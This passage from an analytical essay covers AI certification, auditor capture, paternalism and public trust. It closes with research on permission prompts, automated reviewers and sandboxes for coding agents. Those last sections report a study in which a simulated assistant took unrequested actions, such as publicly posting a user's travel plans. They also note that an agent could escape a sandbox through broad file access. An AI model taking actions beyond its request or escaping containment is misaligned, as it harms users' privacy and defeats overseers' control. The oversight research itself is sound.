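| Highest possible share of reported passes that were true | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a passing report gave the regulator little information beyond what it could have guessed from the overall share of readings within the limit.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so Gujarat's main problem wasn't a shortage of honest or competent auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

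Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Higher pay may have helped along with independence. The regulator also had real power. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Auditors' reports would probably have changed less if nobody had acted on them.

AI would be easier to recheck than a factory, because a second team can test an exact copy of the software, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But it is harder to agree on what to measure. Laboratories can share a standard method for measuring smoke, but doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI.

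### Website seals and credit ratings

A lax certifier can attract the wrong applicants. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a website safety service whose advisory board he sat on. He found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he controlled for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

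Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argues that untrustworthy sites were more likely to seek and obtain the seal, which didn't itself make them worse. Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites are untrustworthy, and 10% of those apply for a seal, compared with 4% of the others. If the certifier approves everyone, 25 of the 415 certified sites are untrustworthy, or 6%. If it rejects 80% of the untrustworthy applicants, the figure falls to 1.3%. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

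TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify most of the bad ones. A better defence is that TRUSTe's standard concerned privacy and SiteAdvisor's ratings covered other dangers, so some of these sites may have met the standard. That wouldn't help a visitor who took the seal to mean the site was safe.

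Credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate have a similar conflict. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### The dispute over health AI laboratories

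Both parties in Washington had become involved before the Coalition for Health AI dropped its plan for a national network of testing laboratories. Fierce Healthcare reports that founding members, including Duke and the Mayo Clinic, had pledged $1.25 million to the coalition, and that some start-ups had agreed to share revenue with it. Two federal health officials were non-voting members of its board until July 2024. Researchers from companies such as Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft led its working groups, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

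Four House Republicans warned in a letter that such laboratories would lead to capture and stifle innovation (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). In October 2025, Makary and Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, wrote in the Washington Examiner that the Biden administration had given large technology companies the power to regulate their smaller rivals, which they called "regulatory outsourcing". Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

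The conflict of interest was real, because large companies helped run a body whose laboratories might have tested their competitors' products. But by Carpenter and Moss's test, this was a risk of capture, not an example of it. O'Neill himself stressed that the coalition had no regulatory authority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says it changed course because hospitals were more interested in monitoring AI after buying it.

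Some of the critics had interests too. The venture-capital firm a16z, for example, invests in start-ups that the laboratories might have tested. Large companies may have wanted the laboratories as a barrier, but investors in start-ups may also have wanted to avoid testing.

O'Neill and Makary's best argument was that the government shouldn't fund a certifier it can't hold accountable. But refusing to fund one doesn't give hospitals any evidence about the products they buy. Private bodies have filled some of the gap. In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn an AI certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals (Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). That certificate covers a health system's use of AI but doesn't replace tests of each product.

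### Industry's advice to the FDA

Companies are also trying to influence how the FDA will regulate generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers, AI developers and health systems, wants evaluation standards to be developed with industry and standards bodies, "not by FDA alone". This could lead to informational capture, because the companies that know most about the products would help design the tests.

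Some of the Chamber's advice is good. It wants companies to show how well a device performs particular tasks instead of claiming general "competency", which would make a certificate easier to interpret. It also accepts the FDA's point about "talk to your doctor" disclaimers. It is less convincing when it asks the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians. The Chamber says the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment, but when patients act alone, there may be nobody in between who can recognise a bad answer.

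Regulators ask for comments because they need the information, so none of this shows capture. The FDA could protect itself by asking independent experts to review the companies' proposals and by keeping some of its test questions secret. If the final policy follows the industry's requests even where the evidence is against them, the case for capture will be stronger.

### Who pays the auditors of advanced AI?

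Independent auditing is becoming a business. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 30 co-authors, proposes giving private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, access to developers' confidential information. It argues that this would avoid relying on companies to grade "their own homework", or on governments alone to have enough expertise.

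Brundage also founded AVERI, a non-profit that studies how such audits should work but doesn't plan to carry them out. By January it had raised $7.5 million, according to Kahn. Its funders include the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, several investors, current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, and AIUC, the insurer of AI agents, which could gain from wider demand for audits. The funders' interests differ, which gives some protection, but none of the funders Kahn names represents the people who use AI.

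Auditors often depend on the companies they examine. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and asks whether auditors can stay independent of the companies that pay them. Investors can add to the pressure. Pennic's *Scarlet Raises $50M to Build AI-Native Medical Device Certification* (2026) reports that Scarlet, which certifies medical devices, raised $50 million in October. Its investors will want it to grow, and a certifier that competes for manufacturers' business may find it hard to be strict.

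OpenAI supports a bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). It may hope that smaller rivals will struggle with the cost, or it may think that audits will make AI safer. Its support fits both explanations, so it is better to look at who would choose and pay the auditors, and whether anyone would check their work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

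Some evaluators have also faced criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Carpenter and Moss accept that activists, as well as industry, can capture a regulator. An evaluator with this outlook might test carefully for catastrophic risks and neglect everyday errors, such as wrong drug doses. Using evaluators with different backgrounds and publishing what each of them tested would both help.

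### Would users do better without certifiers?

Capture is usually a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, suppose that pressure from developers raised the share of unfit systems that pass from 20% to 40%. A certified system would still have an 85% chance of being fit, compared with 70% for one chosen at random. A certificate from a strongly captured certifier can be worse than none, because people who trust it may stop looking for other evidence.

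The results from Gujarat suggest that AI developers could pay into a common fund, which an outside body could use to assign auditors and have other experts repeat some of the tests. This would stop developers from replacing an auditor who gives them a bad result, but it would not remove cultural capture or stop auditors from hoping for a job at an AI company.

The industry can also influence users who are left to judge for themselves. The developer designs the interface, so it decides how confident the answers sound, which ones carry a warning and what evidence appears beside them. A company with this control has less need to influence a regulator, and a user who sees only her own screen is unlikely to notice its influence.

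An outsider can catch a dishonest auditor by repeating the test, but can tell whether a company has made millions of users too confident in its system only by measuring the system's errors. Users are harder to mislead when they get feedback from outside the product, as drivers following a navigation app do.

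## Paternalism and public distrust of institutions

A certifier that is competent and free of industry influence can still have too much power or too little. It may stop adults from using a product they want, or people may ignore what it tells them.

### When a check limits choice

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One party treats another paternalistically by doing something that:

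1. interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. lacks her consent;
3. has no other motive than the belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values.

Checks on AI fit this definition to different degrees. For a medical chatbot, they could take four forms:

| Measure | What it would mean | Does it limit the patient's choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | Nobody may offer the chatbot until a regulator approves it | Yes |
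| Restricting to professionals | Only clinicians may use it | Yes, she can get its advice only through them |
| Safe default | It sends questions about drug doses to a pharmacist unless she changes a setting | Hardly, if the setting is easy to find |
| Certifying | Anyone may offer a chatbot, but only tested ones may carry a mark | No |

Some philosophers worry that defaults manipulate people, because defaults work partly through inertia. Certification only adds information, which is normally considered an alternative to paternalism. It can still reduce choice if app stores and insurers refuse uncertified products, but they may do so to protect themselves, which wouldn't be paternalistic.

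### The case against gatekeeping

Critics of blocking and restricting argue that:

1. Competent adults may take risks with their own health and money.
2. People differ in what they need and how much risk they will accept, but a regulator sets one standard for everyone.
3. Keeping a good product off the market also has victims, who are harder to see than the victims of a bad one.

They conclude that regulators should tell people about the risks and let them choose.

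The strength of the first premise depends on the reason for it. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin identifies two arguments in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. One is that interference usually does more harm than good. This creates only a presumption against interference, since a regulator might show that a particular ban does more good than harm. The other is that free choice has value in itself, whatever its results.

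Many people would choose a strict regulator. In a POLITICO poll of 3,851 American adults in March 2026, 52% wanted the government to slow down drug approvals to ensure proper testing, even if people in urgent need had to wait. Another 33% preferred early access with less thorough safety testing. *Public Opinion, the FDA and Public Health* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026), which comes from an advocacy group that favours strict standards, reports that Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers. A slow regulator gives the 52% what they asked for, but the 33% have not consented to the delay, and some of them may be patients waiting for a drug.

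### What delay costs

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the harm done by delaying new drugs. Congress had tightened drug approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The number of drugs based on a new chemical fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost much more by missing good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

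Later research by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas suggested that the law was only part of the cause. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which hadn't passed the same law. Peltzman also judged whether drugs worked largely from their sales. He assumed that doctors would stop prescribing useless drugs, but doctors often lack the feedback they would need to identify them.

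An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024), however, quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the American market. Kelsey's delay protected Americans because people elsewhere were already taking it. When a chatbot launches worldwide on one day, regulators have no earlier users to learn from.

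More recent evidence favours faster approval in some cases. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that consumers gained when regulators made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, and that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. Regulators had good evidence in both cases, because generics copy known drugs and the vaccines had been through large trials. The results therefore support quicker checks more than fewer checks.

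Suppose a medical chatbot has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it saves 200 lives a year. If it is bad, it causes 200 deaths a year until somebody notices and withdraws it. A review takes a year and would stop a bad chatbot 80% of the time.

cost of the delay = 0.7 × 200 = 140 lives

benefit of the review = 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 = 48 lives for each year a bad chatbot would have stayed in use

The review prevents more deaths than it causes only if a bad chatbot would otherwise stay in use for more than about three years. If the review took a month, the threshold would be about three months. A review that sometimes rejected good chatbots would do somewhat worse. Long reviews are hardest to justify where users would soon discover a fault, as they would with directions. They are easier to justify for diagnosis, where a fault could go unnoticed for years, but a year-long review makes little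 sense for a chatbot that changes every eight weeks.

### Harm to others and uninformed choices

Many checks on AI protect people other than the user. A parent may ask a chatbot about her child's fever, and an employer's software may reject a job applicant who never agreed to its use. A check that protects the child or the applicant doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, so the objection from paternalism doesn't apply to it.

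A person can also choose without knowing what she is choosing. Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge, with no time or common language in which to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage. A hard paternalist might sometimes stop him even if he knew.

Many people who use AI for health advice may be like the traveller at the bridge. In a poll of 1,343 adults by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 65% of those who used AI for health information said that one reason, major or minor, was that it was as reliable as what a health care provider would tell them. Probably few of them had evidence for this.

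Nobody can properly warn people about an untested chatbot, because nobody knows how often it is wrong. Soft paternalism therefore supports making companies test their products and publish the results. Once people have that information in a form they understand, a soft paternalist has to let them choose.

In *Against Autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends going further. She argues that people predictably choose badly even by their own standards, for example by smoking when they want a long and healthy life, and that telling them the facts often doesn't help. She concludes that the state may forbid a choice that defeats the person's own long-term aims, provided that the ban would work, would do more good than harm, and would be at least as efficient as any other measure.

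Conly's argument fits experiments in which people often kept following bad AI advice even after feedback. But her conditions would rule out many bans. A regulator would have to show that the product leaves its users worse off by their own standards, and that a safe default or a warning would not prevent the harm more efficiently.

### A patient with no affordable doctor

The hardest case for gatekeeping is a sick person who can't afford a doctor and wants the advice of an AI that no regulator has approved. KFF found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these users, 19% (about 6% of all adults) said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave that as a major reason.

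Restricting the AI to professionals does nothing for this patient, because she can't afford to see one. A ban helps her only if the AI is worse than whatever she would do without it. Regulators can easily miss this if they compare the AI with a doctor.

Suppose that doctors recognise 90% of emergencies, the chatbot recognises 70%, and people without help recognise 50%. Banning the chatbot would then leave 20 more emergencies unrecognised per 100 among people with no doctor, and 20 fewer per 100 among people who would see a doctor if they couldn't use the chatbot. On these figures, the ban does more good than harm only if more than half of the emergencies are in the second group.

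The KFF poll can't establish which group is larger. Of those who used AI for physical health advice, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so many people use AI before consulting a professional, not as a replacement. But the poll doesn't show how long they waited, or what the other 42% would have done without AI.

The chatbot's advantage over no help is also uncertain. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people using chatbots from 2024 did no better than the control group, so a ban on those models might have harmed the patient very little. Today's models are much more capable, so a ban could now harm her more. Only a new trial with people like her would show how much.

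A certifier could compare the AI with a doctor and with an internet search, and publish both results. Unlike an ordinary pass mark, a finding of "better than searching, worse than a doctor" would both help someone who can't see a doctor and discourage people who can from relying on the AI instead.

### Controlling what people are told

A certifier or designer can also influence people by deciding what information they see. In a 1991 article, Goldman called this epistemic paternalism when it is meant to give people more accurate beliefs. In one of his examples, judges keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, partly because jurors might give it too much weight.

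Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), arguing that people are too confident in their own judgment to correct it reliably. Under his two conditions, the evidence must indicate that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs, and other considerations, such as privacy or fairness, must not weigh against the interference.

Removing an uninformative confidence score from a screen would probably meet both conditions, because people respond to such scores even when they are uninformative. Hiding a chatbot's bad test results to keep the public calm would fail, because it would leave people with less accurate beliefs and protect the company. A label can avoid most of the problem by giving a short result with a link to the full report, which directs people's attention without keeping anything from them.

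### Warrant and uptake

Certification is the least paternalistic of the four measures, but it depends most on trust. A ban keeps a bad product away even from people who distrust the regulator, whereas a certificate protects only people who act on it, and those who distrust the certifier may ignore it even when it is sound.

This objection is about uptake, or whether people act on the grounds they have, while warrant is about whether those grounds are good. If the FDA tests a program thoroughly, there is warrant for relying on it even if a patient ignores the result because she dislikes the president. If she instead trusts a program because it carries a worthless seal that looks official, her reliance is unwarranted.

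Distrust can still bear on warrant when it responds to evidence. A patient who learns that an agency has stopped checking a kind of software has good reason to give its approvals less weight. A change of leadership is weaker evidence, and it concerns new decisions more than old ones. If career staff reviewed a program carefully in 2023 and the program hasn't changed since, a new commissioner doesn't make that review less reliable.

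### What the surveys measured

American surveys from 2026 show low trust in regulators and AI companies, but the figures depend heavily on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 adults about federal health agencies in August, and in April KFF asked about the agencies' independence. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers a February survey on AI, for which the totals come from The Next Web (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a September survey that included AI companies' leaders.

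| What people were asked about | Survey | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA providing trustworthy information about public health | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 59% confident |
| The FDA acting "independently without interference from outside interests" | KFF | 36% confident |
| The US government regulating AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 67% had little or no confidence |
| US companies developing and using AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 59% had little or no confidence |
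| The leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll | 74% had little or no trust |

People expressed much less confidence on the question about independence, which is closest to what a certifier needs, than on the question about information. No more than four in ten people in any party were confident in the FDA's independence.

Confidence in the FDA's information fell by 14 points in under two years, from 73% in September 2024 to 59%. Most of the decline had happened by August 2025, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) asked 1,699 adults the same question. From 2021 to September 2024, between 87% and 94% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic were confident in the main health agencies. By August 2025 this had fallen to between 65% and 70%, while confidence among Republicans had changed little, at 56% to 61%.

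Confidence in the government to regulate AI also changed with the presidency. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or none, according to Pew Research Center (2026). By February 2026, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans. Many people apparently base their confidence on who is in office, and a certifier can't change that by testing better.

People can distrust the government and still want regulation. In October 2026, 66% of Americans, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, wanted more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it, 48% included independent experts outside government and industry, 33% included a new federal agency similar to the FDA, and 21% included AI companies.

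None of these surveys measured what people do. Earlier experiments found only a weak link between trust in an AI and reliance on it. Distrust of a regulator may not make people more cautious, since someone who ignores the FDA might use an uncertified chatbot as readily as a certified one.

Experiments are better evidence of whether an endorsement changes behaviour. In Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment, a seal raised trust only among people who already trusted its issuer. In a 2020 study by Kreps and colleagues, about 2,000 American adults chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. They were about nine percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine endorsed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) than one endorsed by President Trump. The endorser can therefore affect people's choices, at least hypothetical ones, but neither experiment shows that a certifier can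 win over people who distrust it.

### Can more auditing reduce trust?

A distrusted institution often responds by accepting more inspections and publishing more figures. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that this can make matters worse. She thought the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in people and institutions that deserve it, rather than simply more trust.

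BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) reported O'Neill's complaint about "ever more stringent forms of control" over public servants. In her published lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), she argues that these controls reward institutions for appearing accountable. Teachers and doctors spend their time meeting targets that are easy to measure, and the public gets a mass of information it can't assess. She prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent experts judge the substance of the work.

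Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for checking its own work. The organisation then produces records that suit the auditors. An audit can reassure everyone without anyone finding out whether the work is good.

The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's procedures without testing its products. A hospital could likewise record that a doctor reviewed every AI recommendation but never learn how many errors the doctors caught.

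The presenter of *Taking Issue*, a former inspector, disagreed with O'Neill and defended the culture of accountability. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is also evidence against reducing auditing in general, since auditors reported much more honestly when other teams repeated some of their measurements. But those teams measured the smoke again instead of reading the auditors' paperwork, so the result is consistent with O'Neill's and Power's arguments. An AI certifier that wants to earn trust would do better to repeat tests than to demand more documents.

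### Visible enforcement and rival certifiers

One way to restore uptake is to let people see the rules being enforced, through the public sanctions that Knowles and Richards propose. This might persuade people who think regulators are too close to industry, but it is less likely to persuade those who object to the party in power, because they may see a sanction as political.

Another option is to give the public more than one certifier. People already have alternatives to federal agencies on health. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 adults whose advice they would accept if the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. Of these, 42% chose the Academy, 11% chose the CDC, 16% would accept neither, and 32% were unsure. The Academy gives people who distrust the CDC another source of advice, but when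 the two disagree, nearly half of the public would have no adviser to follow.

Rival certifiers could also divide people by party. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats in a year and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. But a KFF poll (2026) with different wording found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trust the CDC for reliable health information. Institutions have divided too, with 29 states and Washington, D.C. saying by early March that they would no longer fully follow the CDC's childhood vaccine schedule, according to KFF.

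If this happened with AI, a developer could choose the certifier its customers liked, and a seal would show which side the company was on instead of how well its product worked. Competition could also weaken the tests. Suppose two certifiers each pass 20% of unfit systems and 95% of fit ones, and err independently. If a developer needs only one seal, 36% of unfit systems will get one. If it needs both, only 4% will, but about 10% of fit systems will fail. Certifiers could reduce the damage by sharing a core set of tests and publishing the results, so that people who trusted different bodies would at least see the same error rates.

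Doctors may be better able to reach people who distrust every agency. In Annenberg's August survey, 87% of adults were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider gave trustworthy public health information, about the same as in 2024. KFF also finds that people in both parties trust providers more than any other source. A patient who ignores the FDA may still take her doctor's advice about which program to use, but the doctor needs good evidence about the program and often has to get it from the FDA.

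## Which checks can be left to users

Users can be left with the checks on AI that need only a fact they alone know, rather than thousands of cases. A patient can leave most of the testing of a medical program to the FDA and her doctor, but only she knows which other pills she took this morning.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore usually put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of the book but thinks this idea deserves its influence.

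The same test can help decide who should check an AI. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot about drug doses, and one answer in 1,000 causes $50,000 of harm. Each person could spend ten minutes of their time, worth $3.33, looking for a mistake, which would catch 20% of the dangerous answers. Or the developer could pay pharmacists $1 million a month to test and correct the chatbot, which would remove 80% of the dangerous answers.

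| Who checks | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Every user | $0.33 million | $4 million | $4.33 million |
| The developer | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Both | $1.33 million | $0.8 million | $2.13 million |

If the developer does nothing, users' checks are worthwhile because they prevent $1 million of harm and cost a third of that. After the developer's work, they prevent only $200,000 of harm, which is less than they cost. With only 1,000 users a month, however, the pharmacists would cost far more than they saved, because only $50,000 of harm would be at stake.

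In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking which party was in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. A user who doesn't know how often a chatbot is wrong can't make that comparison, even if a check would take her only a minute.

### From drivers to cars

American road safety went through a similar argument. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a Federal Highway Administration history, efforts to prevent crashes concentrated on roads and drivers until the 1960s. Safety campaigners called the driver "the nut behind the wheel", and the car industry supported campaigns for more skilful driving. Ford advertised a car with extra safety features in 1956, but it sold badly and the industry stopped using safety as a selling point. By 1965, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads,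 President Johnson said when he signed two new safety laws (*Remarks at the Signing*, 1966).

The lawyer Ralph Nader had told Congress that drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should give them "a second line of defense". He cited government research showing that most crashes involved ordinary, responsible drivers near the limits of their ability. One of the 1966 laws led to federal safety standards that soon required new cars to have seat belts and impact-absorbing steering columns. Claybrook (2006) argues in *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain* that vehicle design was far easier to fix than drivers' behaviour. A manufacturer can redesign a steering column once and protect everyone who buys the car, whereas driver education has to work on each driver separately.

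The death rate per mile has since fallen by roughly three-quarters, although better roads, drink-driving laws and medical care also helped. Drivers still need licences and choose how fast to go. The other 1966 law supported state safety programmes, so Congress added a defence while continuing to rely on drivers.

### The criteria

Users can usually do a check themselves when:

- they soon find out whether the answer was right;
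- checking takes less effort than doing the task without AI;
- errors are common enough to notice and mild enough to recover from;
- they bear the harm themselves;
- they know something relevant that no institution does, such as their own aims and circumstances.

Someone else should take over when:

- errors are rare and severe;
- only a large number of cases can show how good the answers are;
- the system's performance can change without users noticing;
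- other people bear the harm.

Any one of these last four can outweigh everything in the first list. A programmer may get test results within seconds, but if her code controls insulin pumps, patients bear the harm and an outsider should check it too. A user's private knowledge, however, leaves her with part of the checking even when everything else favours an institution. For example, however thoroughly an institution tests a chatbot, the chatbot can't account for an allergy that the patient doesn't mention.

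There are three ways to relieve users of a check. The first is to remove the hazard by changing the product so that the error can't happen or does little damage, as with the steering columns. This works even when nobody is paying attention, but engineers can do it only for some hazards. They can block an AI's access to a folder of private files, but they can't ensure that it never makes a wrong diagnosis.

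The second way is to block or restrict the use, which also stops people who would have benefited from it. The third is to have another party do the checking, such as a pharmacist, a certifier or another program. That party can miss errors too, and has to keep checking as the product changes. An on-screen warning still leaves the check to the user.

### Four everyday uses

| Use | Does she soon learn of an error? | Is checking cheap? | Can she recover? | Who bears the harm? |
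| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code with automated tests | Yes, if a test covers it | Yes | Usually | The programmer, then anyone who uses the program |
| Translating a casual message | Often, from the reply | Partly | Yes | Mostly the sender |
| Drug-dose advice | Rarely | Sometimes | Not always | The patient |
| Voting information | Often too late | Yes | Not after the deadline | The voter, and others if many people get the same wrong answer |

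**Code.** A programmer is the right person to check whether a program does what she wanted, and automated tests let her do it with little effort. But when *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents to write code, only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing it. Just over half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the amount the agents produced. The sample wasn't representative.

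It makes sense to have another checker look for security holes, since ordinary tests often miss them and customers may bear the harm. That checker can be a second AI. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues when it could run the code and see the whole project than when it could see only the latest changes. A second model may miss some of the same problems as the first, so software that could injure people still needs independent human experts to check it.

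Someone who uses AI to translate a dinner invitation for a Portuguese-speaking friend doesn't need a certifier to check it. If the friend asks which Tuesday the invitation is for, the sender learns of the mistake and corrects it. She can also have the message translated back into English, though a second error might hide the first. Only she knows whether she wanted to sound formal or teasing. The same tool would need much more checking for a letter to an immigration office, where a mistake could be expensive and the reply might take months.

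Patients are poorly placed to check a chatbot's advice about a drug dose. Dangerous errors may be rare, a patient may not connect a bad reaction with the advice, and an update could make the advice worse without her knowing. Developers could remove some of the hazard by making the chatbot copy standard doses from the approved label instead of composing them itself. They could also block answers about the most dangerous drugs and refer the patient to a pharmacist. For the remaining questions, someone with medical expertise has to test the chatbot on many cases and keep testing it. The patient still has to mention her other medicines, her allergies and any kidney disease, and the chatbot should ask about them because she may not know that they matter.

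**Voting.** The criteria conflict here. A voter can easily look up a registration deadline, and errors were common in the 2026 test, but she gets no sign that her own answer is wrong until she has missed the deadline. One wrong date can also reach thousands of people in the same district, which could affect everyone with a stake in the election.

It is probably best for the chatbot to show the voter the election office's own page for her address. That removes most of the hazard and leaves her to confirm that the address is current. Someone else should still test whether the chatbot finds the right page, because a voter who has recently moved may not recognise the wrong one.

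### An agent that asks for permission

Many AI agents stop to ask the user before doing something risky, such as deleting files, sending messages or running commands. This safeguard depends on the user noticing the danger in time, as Boeing assumed its pilots would.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The same article describes a more worrying experiment, in which an outside research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

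An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the reviewer had allowed. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. Still, the gap between the reviewer and the testers is so large that neither problem seems likely to explain all of it.

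Other evidence suggests that prompts are a weak check. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for agent use. Developers of safety-critical software approved actions without looking closely more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

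Even attentive users may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

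*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better if they set their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that she was travelling.

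| How participants gave permission | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- |
| They decided on every action | 60% |
| Software approved some actions and asked about the rest | 54% |
| They first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data | 40% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. This postponed the decision until the prompts arrived, when they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't establish this. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, and most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

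### Fixed limits instead of prompts

Developers have begun to replace permission prompts with a sandbox, a set of technical limits that the agent can't cross. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved websites and servers. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with open internet access could send private files to a stranger, and one with access to every file could escape the sandbox. At OpenAI, administrators set some limits that employees can't override (OpenAI, 2026).

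*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work an automated reviewer can save users. In its illustration from OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the automated reviewer approves 713 of them and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer route for four of the rejected actions, so the user gets only three questions.

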